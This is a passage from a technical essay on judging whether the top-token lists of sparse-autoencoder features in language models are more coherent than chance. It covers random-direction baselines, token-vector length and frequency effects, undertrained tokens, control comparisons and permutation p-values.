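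Word vectors differ in the kind of similarity they capture as well as its strength. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compares distances between word vectors in two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, with human judgements of the same words. In Pythia, the correlation was 0.56 for judgements of similarity, as between *car* and *truck*, but 0.21 for relatedness, as between *car* and *road*. The correlations for GloVe, an older set of word vectors, were 0.59 and 0.50.

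An accidental cluster in a modern model is therefore more likely to contain members of one category than words from one scene. This makes it easier to mistake for a concept, because a list of vehicles looks more like a concept than a list containing *car*, *road* and *petrol*. The figures are for Pythia's input vectors, but Papadimitriou and Prince found similar semantic organisation in its output vectors, which it stores separately.

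They also looked at which pairs of words moved closest together after the first 20,000 of Pythia's 142,000 training steps. The largest changes were consistently between rare, often technical nouns and their plurals. So if a random direction favours a rare technical term, the plural may well appear beside it in the token list, and the pair will look like specialised knowledge.

In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) counted tokens as near duplicates if they differed only in spacing, capitalisation or a plural ending. By this definition, 43 per cent of GPT-4's vocabulary is redundant, as is 39 per cent of Gemma 7B's and 35 per cent of Llama 2's. Any token list is therefore drawn from a vocabulary in which such variants are common.

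In a small GPT-style model they trained, the vectors of near duplicates had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.4. For comparison, they created perfect duplicates by giving every token a twin and choosing between the two at random throughout the training text. These twins have the same uses, but their average similarity was only about 0.8. The similarity was higher for common tokens, which receive more updates.

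So 0.7 is close to this model's value for tokens with identical uses, but too high for an average pair of variants. The model was small and trained on only 1.2 billion tokens, and Schäfer and colleagues' plot for the twins shows input vectors. Larger models with longer training may place variants closer together. Until someone measures this in the unembedding matrix of the model in question, 0.4 is a better default, and 0.7 suits only unusually close pairs.

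An average over all pairs of tokens would not reveal these relationships. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, measured the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens in GPT-2 and found a distribution that looked close to normal, with a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.054. A pair with a cosine of 0.7 would be about eight standard deviations above that mean. Such pairs can exist without visibly changing the curve, because GPT-2 has about 1.26 billion pairs of tokens and most are unrelated.

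Luisto also found that cosines near −1 seem to be unheard of, so even words with opposite meanings are unlikely to have opposite vectors. *Hot* and *cold* appear in similar contexts, so their vectors probably have a positive correlation, perhaps 0.3. If *hot* scores 4.2 on a random direction, *cold* then has an expected score of 1.26 and only about a 1 in 4 million chance of being among the bottom ten, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for an unrelated token. A feature that promotes *hot* and suppresses *cold* would therefore be much harder to explain as an accident than one that promotes both. The exact odds depend on the assumed correlation, but the difference is so large that a poor guess wouldn't change this conclusion.

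### How often would a random list appear to have a theme?

Schäfer and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of how often variants should appear together. If 40 per cent of GPT-2's tokens are redundant variants, there are at least 20,100 pairs. Each token has a 10 in 50,257 chance of being in the top ten, so an average list contains the first member of about four of these pairs. A typical token in the top ten scores about 3.8. The second member joins it about 1.4 per cent of the time if the correlation is 0.4, and about 12 per cent of the time if it is 0.7.

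This gives one pair of variants in every 18 random lists at a correlation of 0.4, or about one in every two lists at 0.7. So a single pair is unremarkable, especially when looking at many features. Lists with four or five variants of the same word are rarer, because the word must have that many variants and they must all be close to each other.

Larger families can do more. Suppose that the vocabulary contains 1,000 families of 20 tokens, such as car makers or numbers, and that the tokens in each family have correlations of 0.7 with each other. We can write each token's score as

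s = √0.7 × g + √0.3 × e

where the whole family shares *g*, and *e* is separate for each token. Half the family will exceed 3.55 when √0.7 × g does, which requires *g* to be above 4.24. The probability is about 1 in 90,000 for one family, and so about 1 in 90 for 1,000 families. Ten members of the family would then be competing for ten places with about ten unrelated tokens, so they would fill roughly half the list.

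At a rate of one in 90, a dictionary of 16,384 random directions would contain about 180 such lists. If the correlations are 0.5, the expected number falls to about four, and at 0.4 it is less than one. The sizes and number of the families are guesses, so these figures mainly show how sharply the count depends on the correlation. Without measuring the correlation, we can't tell whether coherent random lists should be common or almost absent.

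A practical response is to group similar tokens before counting how many support a theme. *Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2025) does something similar for a different purpose. Because *What*, *what* and *what* with a leading space are separate tokens for the same word, it clusters the tokens and replaces the original unembedding vectors with the average vector of each cluster. Clustering a feature's list in this way would turn six spellings of *maximum* into one item, and a theme would then need support from several clusters.

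However, grouping loses some information. When Schäfer and colleagues merged near duplicates in their model's vocabulary, it performed as if they had trained it on 5 to 10 per cent less text, so the variants evidently have different uses. For example, if a feature promoted capitalised words at the start of a sentence, its token list would show that pattern, but merging *Now* with *now* would hide it.

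A list can still be evidence even when its tokens come from a tight cluster. If a feature's top tokens are *freezer*, *ice* and *chilled*, one can look up the cosines between their vectors in the unembedding matrix and calculate how likely a random direction is to list them together. The less similar the vectors are, the stronger the evidence from a shared theme, though the reader still has to allow for all the other themes that would have seemed equally good.

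### Where the normal model fails

The scores of a spherical random vector are exactly normal, so the baseline's weak points are the simplifications in the calculations and the choice of a spherical vector.

Relying on cosines between unembedding vectors is a simplification. *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell Us* proves that, for any two unembedding vectors uₜ and uᵥ, one can construct another model that gives the same probabilities on every input but in which their cosine is 1 or −1. For example, adding the same vector *c* to every token's unembedding vector adds the same amount to every logit, which softmax ignores. If *c* is −(uₜ + uᵥ)/2, the two new vectors point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1.

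The order of a random direction's list doesn't change either, because every token's score shifts by the same amount, *c* · *r*. What determines the order is the differences between unembedding vectors. The raw cosine can therefore exaggerate how strongly two tokens move together relative to the rest of the vocabulary. GPT-2's average cosine of 0.27 reflects a component that most of its tokens share. If we treat that component as common to all of them, a raw cosine of 0.7 becomes

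(0.7 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.59

and the variant's chance of joining a token that scores 4.2 falls from 20 per cent to about 9. A raw cosine of 0.4 becomes 0.18, which is a much weaker connection. Schäfer and colleagues don't give the average for their own model, so it is unclear how much of their 0.4 would remain.

The tokens' vectors also have unequal lengths, so some tokens are more likely than others to reach either end of a list. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, address both problems by subtracting the average unembedding vector from each token's vector, then scaling the results to the same length. This makes the equal-length assumption true, but the scores no longer match those the model would produce.

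For a real model, the formulas are unnecessary because one can multiply the unembedding matrix by 1,000 random vectors and look at the resulting token lists. This simulation automatically includes the actual lengths, clusters and shared component, and it takes about as much compute as calculating the token scores of 1,000 features. If the feature's scores include the learned weights of the final normalisation, the random vectors' scores should too.

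Borrowing the results from another model would be risky. Lee and colleagues compared the cosines among 20,000 tokens across models of different sizes. The patterns were similar within the GPT-2 family and among the unembedding matrices of the Llama 3 family, but much less so within Gemma 2. Token lists from random directions in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 may therefore be a poor guide to those in the 9-billion-parameter version.

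Simulation doesn't settle whether a spherical vector is the right comparison. Autoencoders learn decoder vectors that help to rebuild a model's activations, and activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If meaningless features shared this preference, with a covariance matrix Σ across the dimensions of the stream, the covariance of two token scores would be

uₜᵀ Σ uᵥ

and not uₜ · uᵥ. Two tokens that are nearly unrelated under the spherical model could then have strongly correlated scores, if their vectors agree in the few directions where Σ is largest. Geva and colleagues partly allowed for this by drawing random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones.

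## How do token frequency and vector length distort the lists?

The thresholds in the previous section assume that all unembedding vectors have the same length. In real models the lengths differ, and tokens with long vectors tend to fill both ends of a list whatever the feature means. The vectors of tokens with similar frequency also share a direction, so a feature can raise or lower thousands of these tokens together.

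### Long vectors reach both ends

A token score is a dot product, so it depends on the length of the token's vector as well as its angle to the decoder vector:

sₜ = |uₜ| |d| cos θₜ

The length of *d* is the same for every token in the list. If two tokens' vectors are at the same angle to *d* and one is twice as long, its score is twice as far from zero. Over many random directions, the longer vector's scores have twice the standard deviation.

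Suppose that 1 per cent of GPT-2's tokens, about 503 of them, have vectors three times as long as the rest. One common measure of heavy tails is excess kurtosis. For scores with a mean of zero, it is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square, minus 3, which makes it zero for a normal distribution. A normal score with standard deviation L has an average square of L² and an average fourth power of 3L⁴. If ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 1, then:

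- average square: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.08
- average fourth power: 3 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 81) = 5.40
- excess kurtosis: 5.40 / 1.08² − 3 = 1.63

The scores for this random direction have an excess kurtosis of 1.63, which could be mistaken for overwhelming evidence of structure because chance would move the excess kurtosis of 50,257 independent normal scores by only about 0.02. Each token's score is exactly normal across many random directions, but the list has heavy tails because it mixes tokens whose scores have different spreads.

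| | All vectors equally long | 1 per cent three times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 0 | 1.63 |
| Expected top score | 4.24 | 9.1 |
| Expected tenth-highest score | 3.55 | 6.2 |
| Average number of the 503 tokens in the top ten | 0.1 | almost 10 |

Ordinary tokens practically disappear from the lists. In a dictionary of 16,384 random directions, each token with a long vector would appear in about 326 top-token lists and as many bottom-token lists. If all the token vectors had equal length, the average token would appear in about three of each.

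Smaller differences in length also matter. The excess kurtosis of a random direction's scores is three times the variance of L² divided by the square of the average of L². If the lengths have a standard deviation of 10 per cent of their average, the excess kurtosis is about 0.12, which is small but several times larger than the sampling error.

### Which tokens have long vectors?

Yamagiwa and colleagues used β, the bias vector in the final normalisation, to measure how readily GPT-2 small produces each token. The model adds β on every input, so uₜ · β is a fixed bonus or penalty for token *t*. Tokens with longer vectors had larger penalties and were mostly rare. They included known undertrained tokens, also called glitch tokens, which appeared so rarely in training that data barely shaped their vectors. Some glitch tokens, however, had short vectors.

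Part of this relationship is arithmetic. The average cosine between a token's vector and β is −0.225, so a longer vector would usually have a more negative dot product even if its angle were unrelated to frequency. The penalty is still real, because the model uses the dot product.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also projected the token vectors onto the subspaces that GPT-2's 144 attention heads read from and write to, then compared the length of each token's vector with the length of its projection. The average rank correlation between the two lengths was 0.731 for the raw vectors and 0.612 after centring (subtracting the average token vector from each one), so centring alone leaves most of the length effect in place. Rescaling the vectors to equal length changed the correlation to −0.385, and centring before rescaling brought it to −0.146, the closest to zero of the four. These subspaces have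 64 dimensions and a decoder vector spans only one, so the exact figures may not carry over to token lists.

Rare tokens have longer vectors in some models and shorter ones in others. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) compares models of 125 to 760 million parameters trained with Adam, the usual training algorithm, and with a modified version of it. With Adam, the correlation between a token's frequency and the length of its vector was between −0.47 and −0.66, so rare tokens tended to have longer vectors. With the modified version, it was between 0.77 and 0.87, so common tokens did. The lengths in a new model are therefore worth checking directly, which takes seconds.

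### The mean direction and the frequency direction

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk modified Adam to stop the whole vocabulary from drifting in one direction during training. The updates described in the previous section add up to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent leaves the average token vector where it is. Adam enlarges the updates of rare tokens relative to those of common ones, so they no longer cancel. The average vector ended up 63 to 82 per cent as long as a typical token vector in the models trained with standard Adam, and 1 to 3 per cent as long in those trained with the modified version.

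As the previous section showed, a vector that all tokens share can't change the order of a list. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) shows that subtracting the average vector makes the average score zero without changing the spread of the scores. In the toy model from the first section, this subtraction lowers all five of the pet feature's scores by 0.84.

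Differences between tokens along a shared direction can change the order, and frequency produces large ones. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, give a short derivation. If *h* is the vector that the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix, and we average over many contexts, then approximately

log(average probability of t) ≈ uₜ · h̄ − constant

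where h̄ is the average of *h*. A token's log probability should therefore depend on its position along a single direction. Cho and colleagues tested this with a linear regression in four models, from GPT-2 to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and the token vectors explained 86 to 89 per cent of the variation in log probability. When they replaced the probabilities with random numbers, the figure was 0.1 per cent or less, so the good fit doesn't come from having hundreds of dimensions to fit with. They could also change a token's average probability by a chosen factor, up to 20, by editing its vector along this direction.

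The dimensions most correlated with probability were among the top principal components, which are the directions in which token vectors vary most. Even a small component along the frequency direction can therefore affect a feature's list. Suppose token scores along this direction have five times the spread of scores along a typical direction, and a feature has a cosine of 0.2 with it. Frequency then contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 standard deviation to the feature's scores, about as much as everything else combined. If the rest of its score is random, a token three standard deviations above average in log frequency has about a 2 per cent chance of entering GPT-2's top ten, compared with 0.02 per cent without the frequency component. If the cosine is −0.2, common tokens move towards the bottom-token list instead.

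*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that β points roughly along the frequency direction in GPT-2 and BERT. As the first section noted, running every decoder vector through the full normalisation formula adds the same β-dependent scores to every list. Those scores favour common tokens, so this mistake would push *the* and *and* up every feature's list.

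More recent models have a similar bias. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) multiplied vectors that summarise whole passages in Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models by the unembedding matrix. The top tokens were mostly frequent and uninformative. To find the cause, they constructed a vector that would reproduce ordinary word frequencies, then removed one singular direction of the unembedding matrix at a time. (Singular directions are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix stretches a vector along them.) Removing directions from either end of that order changed the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens most. So the effect of frequency may not be confined to the top few directions. However, this evidence is about whole activations, and typical decoder vectors may point less along these directions.

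### Tokens that appear everywhere

In statistics, a hub is a point that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five open models. They gave each model three sets of 50,000 text fragments and counted how often each token was among the ten most likely next tokens. For every model and set, at least one token was in the top ten for more than 10,000 fragments.

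These hubs were common tokens such as *the*, *and*, the comma and the line break, and they were sensible guesses. On one set of texts, the open model Pythia's top prediction was correct 39 per cent of the time when it was a hub and 28 per cent of the time otherwise. The hubs also depended on the type of text. How often a token was a likely continuation correlated more strongly with its frequency in the same collection (rank correlation 0.71) than with its frequency in a collection of books (0.25).

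Nielsen and colleagues found different hubs when they measured distances between the token vectors themselves. The hubs were mostly long runs of spaces in Pythia and fragments such as *remn*, *glimp* and *supernat* in OLMo. These hubs did not correlate with token frequency and had no sensible relation to their many neighbours.

These two results don't identify the hubs of feature lists, because a decoder vector is neither a context nor a token. Counting how many lists each token appears in would still work. With 16,384 features and Gemma-2's 256,000 tokens, a token appears in an average of only 0.64 top-ten lists. A token that appears in 50 is a hub, and if it also appears in 50 lists from random directions, it is weak evidence for any theme.

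### Undertrained tokens

Developers usually build the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, before they train the model, and often from different text. The vocabulary can therefore contain tokens that almost never appear in the model's training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find these tokens from the model's weights.

If a token is almost never the correct answer, nearly all the updates to its output vector come from positions where another token is correct, and these push the vector away from the model's average final vector. Such tokens receive similar updates, so their vectors end up pointing in similar directions. Land and Bartolo averaged the output vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and ranked the rest by cosine distance from this average. For models with a separate input matrix, they ranked tokens by the length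 of their input vectors, which stay short if the token never appears in training. They then prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens, and confirmed a token as undertrained if its probability stayed below 1 per cent.

This confirmed 49 tokens in GPT-2 medium, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B. Confirmed tokens usually made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary.

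Because these tokens share a direction, they can enter a list together. GPT-2's include *InstoreAndOnline*, *reportprint* and *externalToEVA*, and a reader who didn't recognise them might well conclude that the feature was about software. Those with very long vectors also make a direction look statistically unusual. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) had to exclude known glitch tokens because its search for directions with high kurtosis kept finding them.

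Later papers describe other detection methods. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes GlitchHunter, which looks for dense clusters of token vectors, and GlitchMiner, which looks for tokens that make the model most uncertain about the next token. *GlitchPatch* (2026) asks the model to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters, and labels it a glitch token if the model fails any of the three. That definition is too broad for cleaning token lists, because a model can miscount the letters of a word whose vector is well trained. *MUTANT* (2025) adds dummy tokens to the vocabulary before training. These give Land and Bartolo's method a reliable reference, but only people who train their own models can add them.

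Words that appear too often in the training data can also distort the unembedding matrix. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* found groups of objectionable words along some of the matrix's strongest directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and attributed this to the words being over-represented in the training text. A filter for undertrained tokens wouldn't remove these words.

### What the corrections remove

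| Correction | What it removes | Real signal it may destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean vector | The constant added to every score | None, if nothing else changes |
| Rescale vectors to equal length | The advantage of long vectors | The size of the feature's effect on each logit |
| Mask undertrained tokens | Junk tokens that enter lists together | Features that suppress unused tokens |
| Standardise each token's score against random directions | Differences in spread between tokens | The same as rescaling, if the random directions are spherical |
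| Remove the frequency direction | Blocks of common or rare tokens | Features that act on frequency |

Rescaling ranks tokens by how closely their vectors align with the decoder vector, rather than by how much the feature raises their logits. In the toy model, *cat* scores 3.0 and *dog* 2.8, but after centring and rescaling *dog* comes first, with 0.99 against 0.89. The feature would still raise the logit of *cat* more. In a real vocabulary, a token with a very short vector could top the rescaled list even though the feature hardly changes its probability.

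The effect of rescaling also depends on whether the vectors are centred first. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared each token's dot product with β before and after rescaling. Without centring, the two were almost uncorrelated, so rescaling had erased most of the information about how readily the model produces each token. The correlation remained strong when the vectors were centred first.

Standardising against spherical random vectors is equivalent to rescaling without centring. A token's standard deviation across such vectors is proportional to |uₜ|, so dividing by it leaves only the cosine. Drawing 1,000 random vectors therefore only estimates a length that can be calculated directly from the matrix. This correction also does not remove the frequency direction, because it adjusts each token separately, while frequency shifts many tokens' scores together. If the random vectors instead have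 the covariance Σ of real activations, the divisor becomes √(uₜᵀ Σ uₜ), which reduces the scores of tokens that lie along the directions where activations vary most.

Masking is safest when it covers few tokens. Typically only 5 to 50 per cent of Land and Bartolo's candidates were undertrained, so masking all of them would discard many usable tokens, perhaps including the rare words that a specialised feature promotes. Land and Bartolo also suggest that the shared direction lets a model give unused tokens reliably low scores. If a feature does this, even a correct mask would remove the most informative part of its bottom-token list.

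Removing the frequency direction is the riskiest correction. The idea comes from earlier work on word vectors, summarised in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which subtracted the mean and then deleted the top few principal components. Wu and colleagues improved results on a benchmark of text embeddings by up to 14.1 per cent with a related filter. Frequency is mostly a nuisance when text embeddings are used to compare meanings, but predicting text requires frequency information. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studies a few last-layer dimensions that have extreme values on most inputs, and finds that many models use them to favour frequent words. If a feature contributes to that effect, deleting the frequency direction would make its list look like noise.

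The right amount of correction also varies between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* compared six recent models and found that GPT-OSS-120B's token vectors were about 60 times more unevenly spread across directions than those of the next most uneven model.

You don't need any of these corrections to judge whether a raw list is unusual, because the simulated baseline from the previous section already includes the long vectors and glitch tokens. But that baseline doesn't fully account for frequency. In GPT-2 small, a spherical random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the frequency direction, so a feature with a cosine of 0.2 would stand out even if nothing else about it were unusual.

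It helps to calculate the correlation between a feature's scores and log frequency across the whole vocabulary. If the correlation is high, researchers can subtract the part of each score that frequency predicts and print the new list beside the original. A theme that remains in the new list doesn't depend on frequency. If only noise remains, the feature may still serve to make common words more or less likely, but researchers would have to test this on actual text.

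## Which comparison rules out which explanation?

A feature with no clear meaning can still produce a tidy token list. The reader may be good at finding themes in any ten tokens, or the unembedding matrix may move related tokens up the list together. Most features in the layer may also promote the same tokens. No single control rules out all three explanations, so the choice of control depends on which explanation needs to be ruled out.

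| Control | What it holds fixed | What it can rule out | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical random directions | The unembedding matrix | Token clusters, long vectors and glitch tokens as the cause | Learned vectors favour some directions, so even a meaningless one may look unusual |
| Random vectors with the mean and covariance of real decoder vectors | The matrix and the dictionary's overall leanings | A bias that many features share | The shared leanings may be meaningful |
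| Shuffled token labels | The scores | A judge who sees themes in anything | Related tokens no longer rise together, so false positives are easy |
| Other features of the same layer, matched on vector length | The layer, the training and the length | An effect that any feature of that size would have | The other features may be meaningful too |
| The same procedure on a model with random weights | The architecture, the vocabulary and the text | Themes that the procedure creates by itself | A random unembedding matrix has no clusters of related tokens |
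| The feature's own bottom-token list | The matrix and the decoder vector | Anything that affects both ends of the list equally | Some features suppress a coherent set of tokens |

### Shuffled labels make the test too easy

Shuffling randomly reassigns a feature's scores among the tokens, so the top-token list becomes ten randomly chosen tokens. If a judge finds themes in many of these lists, the judge finds themes too readily. But shuffling also breaks the link between the scores of similar tokens such as *Max* and *max*, which would tend to rise together even for a random direction.

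By the rough counts in the section on random directions, ten tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary contain a pair of near duplicates about once in 1,400 lists. For random directions, the rate is about once in 18 lists if the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.4. A list with one pair therefore has a p-value of about 0.0007 against shuffled labels but about 0.055 against random directions. In a dictionary of 16,384 random directions, roughly 900 would pass the shuffled-label test at a significance level where only 12 should.

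Geneticists have had the same problem when interpreting a map of some property of the brain. They score each gene by how closely its activity across the brain matches the map, then test whether the high-scoring genes belong to a category such as "learning". Here, genes correspond to tokens, categories to themes, and the map to a decoder vector. The standard test compares the result with those obtained by assigning genes to categories at random.

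Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, ran this test on 10,000 maps made of random numbers. With mouse data, the average category was significant for 1.5 per cent of the maps, compared with 0.002 per cent when they also scrambled each gene's data, which removed the correlations between genes. The "learning" category was significant for 20 per cent of the random maps. Categories with high false-positive rates appeared more often in published studies, so some of those findings are probably false.

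One way to build a null baseline is to randomise the maps and leave the genes alone, which for token lists means drawing random directions. In *Comparing functional annotation analyses with Catmap*, Breslin, Edén and Krogh (2004) found that shuffling genes gave much smaller p-values for some large categories than shuffling samples did. *A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis Methods* later tested 16 methods on data with no real effect, and four of them produced 4.8 to 37.9 times as many false positives as expected at the 1 per cent level.

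*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar contrast in BERT. Annotators found patterns in 80 per cent of the text sets for the model's own coordinates, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and 14 per cent of random sets of sentences.

### How a better baseline removed an anomaly

A baseline of random directions still requires choosing how to draw them. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation in GPT-2 with an autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, and called these reconstruction errors pathological.

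Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with different random directions. A spherical random vector does not reflect the uneven spread of real activations, so it mostly changes the activation in ways that rarely occur in practice. The model may be less sensitive to such changes.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had already tried to fix this by generating random activations with the mean and covariance of real ones. They then moved from the original activation *x* towards a random one, in the direction

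d = x_random − x

The problem is the −x. Moving this way also removes part of the original activation, which moving along a feature's decoder vector doesn't necessarily do. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two random activations, neither of them the original:

d = x₁ − x₂

They also tried this with two real activations from other positions in the text. They measured the effect on the next-token probabilities with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over about 2 million tokens.

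Compared with the new baselines, the reconstruction errors no longer looked pathological. In layer 6, where most of the experiments were run, the errors changed the predictions about as much as the matched random directions did. The agreement varied between layers, so the baseline may not fully explain the errors' effect on the predictions.

Two other conclusions changed. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that moving towards a real activation had more effect than moving towards a matched random one, which suggested that the model responds to something beyond the mean and covariance. The difference almost disappeared once neither direction included −x. Decoder vectors also looked less special. They always had more effect than spherical random directions, but whether they had more effect than matched ones depended on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used at a time.

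These experiments measured changes in predictions, but a spherical baseline could mislead in the same way for token lists. If most decoder vectors point partly along the frequency direction, their token lists will differ from those of vectors from the spherical baseline, regardless of what the individual features mean.

### When the baseline contains what you are looking for

To draw matched vectors for a token list, one calculates the mean and covariance of all the decoder vectors in a dictionary and samples from a normal distribution with the same values. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, used a related control for directions built from the weights of 21 models. They compared 12 directions with 192 random ones, matched on covariance and length, in each of 315 combinations of model, depth and component. (Matching the length affects the size of the scores but not the order of the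 list.)

A closer match isn't always better, because the baseline may start to include the structure that the test is supposed to detect. If activations are sums of features, then, as Lee and Heimersheim point out, the difference between two real activations is also a sum of features:

x₁ − x₂ ≈ [f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₂)]·d₁ + [f₂(x₁) − f₂(x₂)]·d₂ + …

This suited their experiment, since they wanted a baseline made of directions the model uses, but it would be a poor null for token lists. If x₁ came from a text about refrigerators, the "random" vector might list *freezer*, *ice* and *chilled*, and the real freezer feature would look ordinary.

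The covariance of the decoder vectors can cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose 2 per cent of a dictionary's features concern computer code and have a cosine of 0.5 with a common code direction, while the rest are distributed evenly over all directions. In a model with 3,584 dimensions, the cosine with the code direction has a standard deviation of 0.017 for spherical random vectors and 0.073 for random vectors matched to the dictionary's covariance. A feature with a cosine of 0.15 is therefore about nine standard deviations above chance on the spherical baseline but only about two on the covariance-matched one.

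Both baselines are therefore worth running. If a list beats the spherical vectors but not the matched ones, it is unusual for an arbitrary direction but typical of this dictionary. This could be due to a bias towards common words or a subject that many features share. Reading a few dozen of the matched vectors' lists should help to tell which.

Changing the baseline can also lower the false-positive rate for some themes and raise it for others. When Fulcher and colleagues made their random maps as smooth as real brain maps, the false-positive rate fell for 60 per cent of the mouse categories, but the average rate rose from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent.

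Even a baseline matched to real data in many ways can lack one of its properties. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built from autoencoder features. Copying statistical and geometric properties of real activations made them more realistic, but they still lacked the plateaus around real activations, where small changes barely affect the output.

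### Other features and untrained models

Using other features from the same layer as a baseline avoids having to model what a decoder vector looks like. When Liu and Deng tested the effects of removing features, they paired each feature that had a tidy list with another from the same layer that was active at the same point in the same text and whose decoder vector was within 5 per cent of the same length. This rules out that removing any feature with a decoder vector of that length would have the same effect. However, the second feature also had to fail all three of their tests for tidy lists, so they compared two extremes rather than tidy lists with average ones.

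Liu and Deng also used real features to set the cut-offs for those tests, choosing the median in a layer about two thirds of the way through each model. Half the features in that layer therefore pass each test, as would half the vectors in a random dictionary if the cut-offs were set the same way. This works for comparing layers, which was their main purpose, but the pass rate doesn't estimate how many lists are better than chance.

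A model with random weights is a control for the whole procedure, including training the autoencoder. If researchers still get convincing feature descriptions from it, the descriptions can't depend on anything the model learned. This control is too weak a baseline for top-token lists, because a random unembedding matrix doesn't place *ice* near *chilled*.

One could keep the trained embedding and unembedding matrices and randomise only the layers between them. The residual stream would still contain the embedding of the current token, so an autoencoder might well learn a feature for *ice*. If the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, that feature's list would probably contain *ice* and its neighbours, even though the randomised layers had learned nothing. This version would measure how much coherence comes from the token vectors alone.

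A component can match a random baseline and still be useful. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the singular values of trained weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama with those expected of random matrices. The matrices that carry the attention heads' output back to the residual stream were fairly close to the random prediction. The heads can't affect the model without these matrices, so the statistic must not capture everything the matrices do. Similarly, a feature's token list may look random because the feature acts through later layers.

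### The feature's own bottom-token list

Multiplying a decoder vector by −1 reverses the order of its scores, which turns the top-token list into the bottom-token list. A spherical random vector is as likely to be *r* as −*r*, so its two lists are statistically alike. For any measure of coherence C, the gap

W = C(top) − C(bottom)

is therefore as likely to be positive as negative. Long vectors, glitch tokens and clusters of related tokens affect both lists equally. So does a generous judge, provided that nobody tells the judge which list is which.

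One feature's gap is weak evidence, because even a meaningless feature has about an even chance that its top list will be the more coherent of the two. Many features together can give strong evidence. If a judge compares the two lists for 100 randomly chosen features and prefers the top list for 65, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.002, assuming the features are independent.

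This control suits sparse autoencoders because a feature's activation is never negative, so its top list always contains the tokens it promotes. The weight columns that Cui and colleagues study can have positive or negative activations, and a change of sign reverses the list, so there is no reason to expect the top list to be the more coherent one.

A feature that truly suppresses some tokens can have a coherent list of tokens at both ends. For one direction in the open model Mistral-7B, Cui and colleagues found variants of *field* at one end and variants of *complete* at the other. The gap in coherence between the two lists is small, as it would be if both were noise. A small gap therefore counts against a feature only if neither list is coherent.

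The symmetry also fails if the decoder vectors have a nonzero mean. If they all leaned slightly towards common words, for example, readable words would tend to rank near the top for every feature and rare fragments near the bottom. A judge would then prefer the top lists to the bottom lists even if no feature had a meaning of its own. Random vectors with the same mean would produce a similar preference, so researchers should test such vectors before attributing the preference to the features.

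### Testing one feature

For a feature chosen without looking at its list, the test has five steps:

1. Choose the statistic, the length of the list and any corrections.
2. Calculate the statistic for the feature.
3. Draw *m* random directions and put them through exactly the same procedure.
4. Count the directions that score at least as high as the feature. Call this number *b*.
5. Calculate p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

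If 4 of 999 random draws exceed the feature's score, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The formula adds one to both counts to include the feature itself, because a meaningless feature is another random direction. It is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so its probability of ranking fifth or higher is 0.005.

Using *b*/*m* instead is dangerous when there are many tests, although it gives almost the same answer here. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If geneticists run 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and those 30 will pass every correction for multiple testing.

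The formula needs more care with shuffled data because the same arrangement can come up twice. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact. Random directions almost never repeat, so they don't have this problem.

With m random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), however strong the evidence. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) reports tests with 100 draws, so the minimum was 0.010. All eight comparisons with random directions had this p-value, although the observed effects ranged from 0.138 to 0.761. It helps to report the effect size too, because the p-value is the same for all of these results.

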